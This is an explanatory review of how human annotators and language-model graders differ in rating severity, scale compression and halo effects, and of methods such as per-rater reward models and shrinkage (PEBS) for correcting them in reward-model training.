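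Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that if welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, then the only correct way to compare people is to give everyone a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who both get their worst possible outcome have no preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. But this rule has implausible results, such as counting someone who can imagine greater bliss as worse off than another person in the same circumstances. Hausman concludes that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub (1996) replies that Hausman's arguments for the 0-to-1 rule fail, and that his way of rejecting this account of welfare could also undermine other plausible accounts.

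Hausman's example has a parallel in ratings. If two raters find an answer equally useful, the one who can imagine a much better answer may still give it a lower score.

Someone who accepts that raters should have equal influence still has to choose what to equalise. Suppose one rater gives half of all responses a 1 and half a 7, while another gives one 1, nine 3s, nine 5s and one 7. Both use the full range, so rescaling their ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes the usual gap between good and bad responses 1 for the first rater and 0.33 for the second. Z-scoring makes the gaps 2 and 1.5, which is much closer to equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equalising the variance, as z-scoring does, partly because of cases like this.

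All of this applies to ratings only by analogy. Raters place responses on a slider without considering gambles, so a score of 70 out of 100 needn't correspond to a utility of 0.7.

### Can scores beat rankings if we know nothing about the scale?

Wang and Shah proved that discarding the scores and keeping only each rater's ranking can waste information, even when raters' scales differ in unknown ways. They assume that each response has one true value and that each rater gives higher scores to better responses, but otherwise the raters can use the scale however they like.

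In the simplest case, each of two raters scores one of two responses, assigned at random. Neither rater has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's rule is to pick the response with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = d / (1 + d)

and d is the difference between the scores. The larger the difference, the more likely the rule is to trust it.

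In the earlier table, rater A scores three points higher than rater B. If A scores R4 and B scores R2, the scores are 7 and 2. The higher score belongs to the better response, and the rule picks that response 92% of the time. If the assignment is reversed, A gives R2 a 5 and B gives R4 a 4. The higher score now belongs to the worse response, but the difference is only 1, so the rule still picks the better response 25% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 58% of the time. Always picking the higher score would be right exactly half the time, because it would always pick the response that A scored.

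The rule works because a misleading difference is always smaller than the correct difference under the opposite assignment. Let f and g be the two raters' scoring functions, and let response 1 be better than response 2. The better response's lead is f(x₁) − g(x₂) under one assignment and g(x₁) − f(x₂) under the other. The sum of these leads is

[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + [g(x₁) − g(x₂)]

Both brackets are positive, because each rater would score the better response higher. So if one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in magnitude.

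The guarantee can reduce accuracy when raters share a scale. If both raters used B's scale, R2 and R4 would always score 2 and 4, so picking the higher score would always be right, but Wang and Shah's rule would be right only 83% of the time. They also proved that no rule without a random element is guaranteed to beat guessing in this setting. When many raters score each response, comparing means or medians isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either.

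The proof also requires that responses be assigned to raters at random. If the lenient rater always gets the worse response, the rule is not guaranteed to beat guessing. Ties on short scales weaken the result, because the proof assumes that a better response always gets a strictly higher score.

More importantly for X and Y, Wang and Shah assume that raters agree about which response is better. Their result shows that scores contain information about a shared quality even when raters use different scales. It doesn't show whether Cleo's preference is stronger than Ana's, or whether her preference should count for more.

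### Does severity reflect beliefs?

Some differences in severity correlate with differences in belief. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

When an annotator is harsher on some kinds of items than on others, which is called differential rater functioning, correcting for a single offset can make some scores worse. Suppose an annotator rates the toxicity of anti-Black posts one point lower than other annotators do, and the toxicity of posts in African American English one point higher. If three quarters of the posts are anti-Black and the rest are in African American English, the annotator's average is half a point low. Adding half a point to every score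 halves the gap on anti-Black posts but widens the gap on posts in African American English to 1.5 points.

These scores seem to reflect real beliefs, but a developer still has to decide whether a reward model should learn them and how much influence they should have.

*Just a strange pic* (2025) found that annotators judging the safety of AI-generated images gave higher harm ratings if their comments expressed concerns about care, equality or purity. This evidence is harder to interpret. The annotators' values may have made them stricter, or the images may have been more harmful, which would produce both more moral concern and higher ratings.

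In *PluriHarms* (2026), 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits of annotators significantly predicted harm ratings, but they explained only 2.3% of the variance. The paper notes that most of the variance comes from the prompts, which limits how much annotators' traits can explain. If differences between annotators made up 10% of the variance, for example, the traits would explain nearly a quarter of those differences.

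Raj tested six traits of PRISM's participants, including age, education and political orientation, against their estimated offsets and slopes. After a correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Demographic groups are therefore a poor substitute for data on individuals. The offsets could still reflect real preferences rather than habit, because age and politics are also poor predictors of what someone wants from a chatbot.

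Questionnaires about values can also pick up response styles. *D3CODE* (2024) grouped annotators by their answers to a morality questionnaire. One group agreed most with every dimension, and another agreed least with most of them. The groups may differ in the strength of their moral convictions or in acquiescence. If the annotators who agreed most also tend to give high offensiveness ratings, a correlation between values and severity could come partly from how they use both scales.

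### Is there a preference to preserve?

A low or high score may also reflect no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's ratings, using methods that survey researchers have developed since the 1960s. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- a non-attitude, where the person has no real preference but answers anyway
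- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time
- a measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misread the task
- a genuine preference

They applied these categories to 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

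A strong reaction can also depend on wording. In the harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A developer who saw only one of these scores might mistake it for a firm conviction.

As noted earlier, inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. The correlation is strong (−0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues interpret it as a systematic bias towards permissiveness. But if most prompts deserve a score above 50, people who answer at random will also have lower averages. And someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. So the correlation alone doesn't justify removing permissive annotators, some of whom may have considered views.

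### Separating habit from opinion

A developer can compare how a rater scores in different situations, but each comparison relies on an assumption.

| Test | Result that suggests habit | Result that suggests opinion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor responses with agreed scores | The rater is severe about the anchors too | The rater gives the anchors the agreed scores | Raters have no real disagreement about the anchors |
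| Unrelated questions | The same pattern appears | The pattern disappears | Habits carry over to other subjects and question formats |
| Several kinds of content | The rater is equally severe about all of them | The rater is severe about only one | A habit affects all content equally, and an opinion doesn't |

Suppose an annotator scores medical answers 2 points lower than other annotators, and answers about spelling and arithmetic 0.5 points lower. If people don't really disagree about spelling and arithmetic, the half point is probably a habit of scoring low and the other 1.5 points are specific to medicine. The developer could then add 0.5 to all of the annotator's scores, which would keep the 1.5-point difference on medical answers. Centring the medical scores would remove all 2 points.

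Good anchors are hard to find. Nearly everyone gives a correct sum the top score and a wrong one the bottom score, so these anchors show little about how a rater uses the middle of the scale. An answer that gets six of ten sums right would be more informative, but people may sincerely disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 5. Anchoring vignettes have the same weakness.

Comparing a rater's scores across kinds of content can lead us to mistake a broad opinion for a habit of scale use. Someone who thinks all chatbots are too wordy will score every kind of answer low. Ratings of unrelated things, such as films or train journeys, would help reveal this if the person uses the scale normally for those. We can also mistake a habit for an opinion, since a rater may be unusually cautious about giving high scores only in medicine, where the stakes are higher.

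The same comparisons work for slopes. If Cleo's scores for most pairs of responses are about as far apart as Ana's, her 80-point gap between X and Y probably reflects a strong preference. If she also gives a 10 and a 90 to two equally uncontroversial recipes, the gap between X and Y probably reflects how she uses the scale.

Repeating a question can't separate a stable habit from a stable opinion, because both produce the same score again.

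These tests need a fair amount of data. If the differences between one rater's scores and the agreed scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 medical answers and 20 neutral ones give the 1.5-point estimate a standard error of 0.32. That is precise enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points, but detecting a difference of half a point would take about 100 answers of each kind.

Even a difference that is clearly specific to medicine could have several causes. The annotator may know more about medicine, may value caution more, or may read "helpful" as "safe to follow". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. If annotators interpret a criterion differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they interpret it the same way and still disagree, the developer may need a reward model that can represent more than one view.

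## Can a reward model learn each rater's scale?

A developer who knows who gave each rating can train a reward model to predict individual ratings instead of averages. The model takes the rater's identity as an input along with the response. In the simplest design, its prediction has two parts:

predicted score = f(x) + g(x, j)

Here f(x) depends only on the prompt and response, x, and g(x, j) adjusts for rater j. After training, the developer drops g and uses f as the reward. For raters A and B from the earlier table, f could learn the average of their scores, with g at +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Because g can depend on the response, it can also represent a rater who is strict about poetry and lenient about code.

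A Rasch model estimates a separate quality for every response, so it can't score a response that nobody has rated. A reward model predicts quality from the text, so it can score unrated responses. It also lets us compare raters who rated none of the same responses, but only if we assume that similar texts are similarly good.

### Speech ratings

Some of the most direct tests come from research on how natural synthetic speech sounds. *MBNet* (Leng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) used data from a 2018 contest in which 267 judges scored 20,580 clips from 1 to 5, with four judges per clip. Its mean network predicts a clip's average score, and a smaller bias network predicts how far a particular judge's score will differ from that average. Because judges could give only whole numbers, training ignores errors of less than half a point.

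Researchers use such predictions mainly to rank speech systems. On the 2018 data, the rank correlation with the judges' ranking of systems was 0.949 for MBNet and 0.922 for an older model trained only on averages. On data from a 2016 contest that neither model had trained on, the correlations were 0.920 and 0.862. Without its bias network, MBNet reached 0.934 on the 2018 data and 0.916 on the 2016 data. The bias network therefore accounts for just over half of the improvement on the 2018 data (0.015 of 0.027), but very little of it on the 2016 data (0.004 of 0.058).

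The bias network did learn something about the judges. When Leng and colleagues gave it the identities of the four judges who had scored each clip, the correlation between the predicted scores and the clips' average scores rose from 0.647 to 0.740. With four random judges, it fell to 0.527. So even an average of four scores depends noticeably on who gave them.

### Which average?

*LDNet* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) used a single model to predict each listener's score directly, and tried two ways of getting one score per clip from it. The first averages the predictions for every listener in the training data. The second adds a fictional "mean listener" to the training data, with the average of the real scores as its score for each clip, and then uses the prediction for that listener.

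Adding the mean listener and using its predictions raised the rank correlation for systems from 0.870 to 0.886 on a dataset with eight ratings per clip, but only from 0.976 to 0.979 on the 2018 data, which has four. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger with eight ratings because their average is more reliable to learn from.

The two methods can give different answers when raters aren't randomly assigned to responses. In the earlier example, a lenient team scores most of the long responses and a severe team scores most of the short ones, which gives long responses a false one-point advantage. A mean listener and a mean network like MBNet's both learn this advantage because they learn from average scores. A model that predicts each rater's scores separately can learn that each team scores long and short responses alike. Averaging its predictions over all the raters then removes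 the advantage. The speech data can't show this difference because judges scored random clips.

If each team scores responses of only one length, neither method is safe, because we can't tell from the ratings whether the length or the team caused the gap in scores.

The rater adjustment can also absorb real differences in quality. Suppose one annotator rates only medical answers, and these are a point worse than the rest. The model may learn instead that this annotator is a point too strict. If it does, medical answers will score as well as any others once the developer drops the adjustment. Penalising large adjustments during training makes this less likely, but it also leaves more of the annotators' real severity in the reward. It is better to have several annotators rate both medical and other answers.

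The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each rater. Suppose A rates 900 responses and B rates 100 different ones. If A's offset is 3 and B's is 0, a mean listener will have an offset of about 2.7, while weighting the raters equally gives 1.5. Neither figure necessarily matches how the model's users would rate.

If raters want different things, the average rating may not reflect what any of them wants. Suppose half of them give detailed answers a 6 and concise answers a 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both kinds of answer then average 4. To satisfy both groups, the developer has to keep the rater-specific part of the reward model when using it.

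### Heads, embeddings and inferred users

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, called a head, on top of a shared language model. In one dataset, 18 annotators had labelled 27,665 social media posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The majority vote of the 18 heads predicted the majority vote of the real labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 59.5. A model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3. Separate models for each annotator scored 53.5 and took seven times as long to train as the heads.

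The heads did less well at detecting emotions in a dataset with 82 annotators, where they beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators never used a particular label, so their heads had no positive examples of it to learn from. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

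Heads can also show where people are likely to disagree. For hate speech, the variance between the heads' predictions matched real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A developer could use this variance to choose which posts a person should review.

In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) represented each annotator with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. They also tried a second embedding based on the labels the annotator had given to other texts. The largest gains were on a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators who gave about 41 labels each. Using both embeddings raised one model's accuracy at predicting individual labels from 47.1% to 64.6%, while adding the annotator's ID to the text instead lowered it to 39.2%. On a hate speech dataset, the same model gained less than two points from the embeddings.

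The benefit disappeared for annotators who weren't in the training data. On the sentiment data, accuracy was 37–41% with embeddings and 43.9% without them. On four other datasets, embeddings made little difference or lowered accuracy by up to about 1.5 points.

Grouping annotators is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. It reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, with less computation than individual models. Pooling labels within a cluster should help with annotators who gave few. However, two annotators who would rank texts identically could end up in different clusters because one is stricter.

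*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that can adapt to new users. One network condenses a few of the user's choices between pairs of responses into a list of numbers. The reward model then uses those numbers to score other responses for that user.

In a test with two simulated users, one always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The adaptive model predicted 74.8% of their choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. But the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so a model that ignored the user could hardly beat chance. Real people agree about many answers, so the adaptive model's advantage would probably be smaller with them.

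The scale of the learned rewards also varied widely between users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others. This puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who chooses almost at random gets scores near 0.5 for everything, so the method treats inconsistent choices as weak preferences.

A few choices may give little information about a user. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model relies more on the user's numbers when those numbers give a clear signal and less when they are uncertain, which resembles shrinkage.

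### A line for each rater on top of a fixed reward model

The PEBS method applies shrinkage explicitly. Raj starts with a finished reward model and leaves it unchanged, which makes the method cheap to add. The steps are:

1. For each rater, fit a line that predicts the rater's scores from the reward model's. This gives a slope and an offset.
2. Estimate how much the true slopes vary between raters (τ²) by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimated slopes. Do the same for the offsets.
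3. Pull each rater's slope and offset toward the average.

The third step uses a weighted average:

shrunk estimate = w × rater's estimate + (1 − w) × average of all raters

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the sampling variance of the rater's estimate, which falls as the rater gives more scores. In the PRISM data, τ² for offsets is 115.7, so true offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 1–100 scale. Individual scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With five ratings, V is 23.5²/5 = 110 and the weight is 0.51, so if a participant scores 20 points above the average line, PEBS predicts that their future scores will be about 10 points above it. With 20 ratings, the weight is 0.81.

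PRISM suits this method because Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous ID. Raj tested each of the 1,394 participants' lines on ratings he hadn't used to fit it.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 | (baseline) |
| Separate line for each participant, no shrinkage | 23.7 | 7.02% |
| Shrunk slopes only | 25.3 | 0.74% |
| Shrunk offsets only | 23.6 | 7.46% |
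| PEBS (both) | 23.3 | 8.58% |

Offsets account for most of the improvement. They helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions, because estimating an offset requires only a participant's typical score. An error of 23 points leaves much unexplained, including noise and differences in taste.

The gain was 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, but 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. Answers in one conversation share a topic, and the participant's mood may be similar throughout, so a score is easier to predict if the line was fitted to other scores from the same conversation. In the whole-conversation test, a more complex method called P-GenRM, which groups people around learned prototypes, had a gain of 8.13%.

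PEBS beat the common line once participants had given at least five ratings, but did worse than it at around three. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed 20 ratings to match the common line. Demographics can't make up for newcomers' missing ratings, because they explained almost none of the variation between PRISM's participants.

PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. Some of these cases may be due to chance, but shrinkage gives inaccurate estimates for people who are truly unusual and have given few ratings. Raj recommends checking for this when unusual raters matter to a decision, since they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

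### What do the lines measure?

Raj attributes most of the variance in PRISM's slopes to differences in values. His evidence is that the slopes vary far more than rating noise would explain, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6. This suggests the differences between participants are real, but those differences could come from scale habits as well as values.

A flat slope may also mean that the participant disagrees with the reward model. In a regression, the slope is

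slope = correlation × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of predictions)

Suppose two participants' scores both have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1. If one participant's scores correlate with the predictions at 0.6 and the other's at 0.2, their slopes are 15 and 5. They spread their scores equally widely, but the second has different tastes or is less consistent.

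Offsets are also ambiguous. PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations, so they have almost no responses in common, and their ratings can be compared only through the reward model. Raj trained that model on choices between answers to the same prompt, which don't show whether one prompt's answers are better than another's. Someone who asks questions that language models answer badly may therefore look severe. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants no guidelines about what counts as a good answer, so some of the differences between participants may reflect legitimate standards.

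### Does this lead to better training?

PEBS can't improve predictions of which of two answers a participant prefers, because positive slopes preserve rankings. Raj argues that the correction still matters because training depends on how much two rewards differ as well as which is higher.

On held-out choices, the standard training loss fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was near zero. Raj attributes the average drop to a minority of participants with unusual offsets. That explanation is puzzling because an offset cancels when the same participant rates both answers. Only the slopes should affect this loss, and they barely improved the prediction of ratings.

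In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on new participants' choices rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. A line with a positive slope can't reverse the reward model's preference, so much of this gain may come from replacing participants' noisy choices with the reward model's judgments.

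A developer who trains on absolute ratings has more reason to care about offsets. They could convert each score y to the reward model's scale with (y − b)/a and retrain on the results. But this could give too much influence to people who disagree with the reward model, because disagreement lowers their estimated slopes. With slopes of 15 and 5, a 10-point gap between two answers becomes 0.67 for the first participant and 2 for the second, although both use the scale equally widely. Estimating slopes from anchor responses with agreed scores would reduce this problem.

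The evidence for PEBS comes from a single-author workshop paper, and the results vary between datasets. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on harm ratings from *PluriHarms*, but shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes increased it. Raj also developed a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the gain. Its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets, but on a fifth, which used a five-point preference scale, it predicted 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%.

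PEBS sometimes failed when transferred to other base models, more than doubling the error with reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B and trained to predict coherence. These tests used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five criteria as if they were raters. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how well PEBS works for human raters. On PRISM and *PluriHarms*, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models he tried.

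### New raters and privacy

If the developer drops the rater's part of the model, it can make predictions without a new rater's identity, but these may still not suit new people. *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (2021) describes how speech predictors, including MBNet, tend not to generalise well to other listening tests. A new test usually has different speech systems as well as different listeners, so poor results could come from either.

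Learning each rater's habits also means storing information about them. Deng and colleagues argue that their method protects privacy because it needs only anonymous IDs. Yet when they clustered the embeddings built from annotators' labels, the clusters differed in their typical demographics. An embedding may therefore reveal demographic information that an annotator never disclosed. The risk is greater in a dataset like PRISM, where the ID is also linked to a detailed profile.

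A mean listener protects annotators' privacy better than averaging over all listeners, because the developer can delete the other listeners' embeddings after training. Averaging requires keeping them. HelpSteer2 was released without any rater IDs, which protects annotators further but prevents other researchers from correcting for severity. A compromise is to release random IDs with no profiles attached, though a long record of someone's ratings may still reveal their opinions.

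## Do language models used as graders show the same effects?

A developer can avoid storing information about annotators by having a language model score the responses instead. If one model scores everything with the same instructions, a constant offset in its scores cancels when the developer compares responses, but compression and halo effects remain. The offset still matters if the developer uses a cut-off, mixes the model's scores with people's, or switches models partway through.

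### Early reports

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score news summaries and chatbot replies. One score often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also usually gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many responses tied.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had the same two model families rate summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at numbers like 90 and 95, and the models rarely gave a score from 1 to 60. This is range restriction near the top of the scale, but not necessarily leniency. Stureborg and colleagues point out that school marks often leave the bottom of the scale unused too, so a model's 80 may correspond to a person's middling score.

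Other early studies compared models' scores with people's directly. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024), GPT-4 gave 120 answers an average of 4.34, and one of the researchers gave them 4.15. GPT-4 had written half of those answers. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human-written ones. They suggest that a model may use the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it grades. But the human judges agreed very little about these summaries (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard.

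*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a task with clearer answers. Eleven language models and two text-matching rules marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The paper reports a tendency towards leniency, but the graders that agreed best with people failed correct answers more often than they passed incorrect ones, which looks like severity.

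If most answers are correct, a grader can make more harsh mistakes than lenient ones and still be more likely to misjudge an incorrect answer than a correct one. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader fails 5% of the correct answers and passes 15% of the incorrect ones. It makes four harsh mistakes and three lenient ones, but it is three times as likely to misjudge an incorrect answer as a correct one. We can't tell from counts of mistakes whether a grader is lenient unless we also know how many answers were correct and how many were incorrect.

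These studies used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations. More recent work uses newer models and better methods for studying raters.

### Twelve models grade the same essays

The most thorough test is *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint from August 2026. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored every essay in a set three times, so differences between models on that set can't come from being given different essays. The author wrote down the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

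ENEM essays receive up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. These are five of the twelve models.

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, or 44 points per criterion, which is slightly more than one 40-point step on the scale. But all twelve models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a grader by its correlation would not have shown how severe it was. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its scores were 147 points too low on average.

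Eleven of the twelve models graded more harshly than the human raters did. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the raters. If they were generous, that would explain part of the models' apparent severity. The 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on the human scores, though.

The English essays provide a better standard for comparison because two trained raters scored each one. All 11 models were harsher than these raters on all four sets of essays. Averaged over the sets, the models' scores were lower by 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. Those two raters may have been unusually alike, since the trained TestDaF raters described earlier differed widely in severity.

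Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Another 14.3% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% came from the same model giving an essay different scores on different attempts. The rest reflected differences between essays and topics. A developer can remove the 16.7% by subtracting each model's offset and the 7.8% by averaging many attempts by the same model, but neither correction removes the disagreement about particular essays.

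The audit's sole author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, is an independent researcher who used language models extensively to collect and analyse the data and draft the paper. Nobody outside the project verified when he fixed the analysis plan. But he released the scores and code for other researchers to check, and he reports several results that went against his hypotheses.

### Do models avoid the ends of the scale?

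On the ENEM essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below them. This looks like compression, in which a grader scores weak work too high and strong work too low. It would appear as a slope below 1 in the rater's line used earlier.

Random error in the human scores could produce the same pattern, just as it makes anchors chosen for their high scores seem to get worse later. Many essays in the top fifth got there partly by luck, so even a perfect grader would seem harsh on the top fifth and lenient on the bottom fifth.

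To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models with the other human rater. An essay that the first rater scored too high by chance is no more likely than any other to be scored too high by the second. If the second rater's scores fall back toward the average, the models' scores should too, and the difference between them should stay the same.

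With this check, all 11 models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. They didn't compress it on the third, and on the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the pattern reversed and models were relatively more generous to better essays. So a developer can't assume that a model compresses the scale, or that adding a constant will correct its scores. To find out, the developer needs anchor responses from the whole range of quality.

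### Do models show more halo than people?

Models often produce scores for several criteria in one output, so each score can influence the next. When GPT-4 scored summaries this way, its scores for coherence and consistency with the source article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Stureborg and colleagues also varied the position of coherence in the list of criteria. GPT-3.5's coherence scores correlated with experts' at 0.40 when coherence came first, but at 0.36 or 0.37 when it came third or fourth.

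True halo can't explain the gap between 0.979 and 0.315, since the summaries were the same. But random error in people's scores lowers their correlation, so the gap exaggerates the difference in halo.

The essay audit measured halo as the correlation between a grader's residuals on different criteria. In the planned comparison, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained human raters. However, the models scored Portuguese essays, while the human raters scored English essays on different criteria.

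Sunkavalli then had the models score the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed. On one set, the models' median correlation was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the models' median was 0.37, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo on either set than the human rater who showed more of it.

The reversal is weak evidence that people show more halo. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters without the models, their correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26, much lower than in the joint analysis. A likely reason is that 11 models outnumbered two people, so the joint estimates of quality mostly reflected the models' ratings. If both people liked something about an essay that didn't raise the models' ratings, their residuals would be positive on every criterion, and the analysis would count this as halo.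 Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

The evidence for the remedy, scoring each criterion in a separate call, is clearer because it compares each model with itself. In a test of six cheaper models, separate calls reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This method requires five calls per essay instead of one.

### Models that flag more hate speech than people do

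Sachdeva and Boudol applied the many-facet Rasch model to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The language models answered the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. To compare them with people, the researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the language models' severities and the thresholds.

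All nine models were more likely than the median person to rate comments as hateful. They also differed from each other. Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's, a difference of 1.09 logits.

How readily the models flagged a comment depended on the question. All nine were especially ready to answer yes when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, one comment profanely told an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally, while safety training makes them apply the hate speech label to almost any negative remark near a mention of an identity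 group.

The models' severity also varied by target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. This is differential rater functioning, so subtracting a single offset per model would not remove it. These differences are measured against human ratings, which may themselves be biased about these groups.

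When the researchers fitted a scale to the models' answers alone, several questions had thresholds out of order, a sign that the answer options were poorly used. Kennedy and colleagues had found the same problem with people. Among the models, it was worst for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76. Agreement can be high if the models mostly choose the same one or two options and rarely use the others.

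When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, four models became significantly more reluctant to flag comments. These four had the lowest scores on a general index of capability. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. More capable models are usually newer, so changes in training could explain this just as well as better judgment. The comparison also rests on only 70 comments.

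### Which summaries are hard to grade?

Two graders can have the same severity and still make mistakes in different places. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in how 17 small open-weight models (0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters) and eight people graded 1,600 news summaries.

They fitted one Rasch model to the people and another to the language models. Each fit has its own zero point, so the study can't show which group was more lenient. Instead, the researchers calculated how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion fell from the values that the fit predicted:

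hardness = average of |actual rating − predicted rating|

A high value means that raters gave unexpected scores even after allowing for quality, severity and the difficulty of the criterion.

The human and model estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation for hardness was only 0.09 in both comparisons, which suggests that different cases were hard for people and for models.

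Some of that weak correlation may be noise. Each human hardness value is an average of at most eight ratings. If the values had a reliability of 0.3 for people and 0.5 for models, the correlation couldn't be expected to exceed 0.39 even if the same cases were hard for both groups:

√(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.39

The differences between criteria are more convincing because they average over 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its value was above the group's median. For factual consistency with the article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Checking a summary's facts against an article may be difficult for small models, while people may disagree about what makes writing coherent.

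Stureborg and colleagues had used the same collection of summaries and found that GPT-4 often gave low consistency scores to summaries that people scored highly. Both studies suggest that developers should check a model's consistency scores against human scores before relying on them.

Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, using features such as the length of the summary and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other case, their method ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a developer decide which cases to send to people first, but it would miss many of the cases it is meant to find.

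### Are model graders generally lenient?

The direction of the difference between models and people varies from study to study.

| Source | Graders | What they scored | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Event-level Knowledge Editing* | GPT-4 | Models' answers | Slightly more lenient |
| Stureborg and colleagues | GPT-4 | Factual consistency of summaries | Harsher |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | 12 models | Student essays | Mostly harsher |
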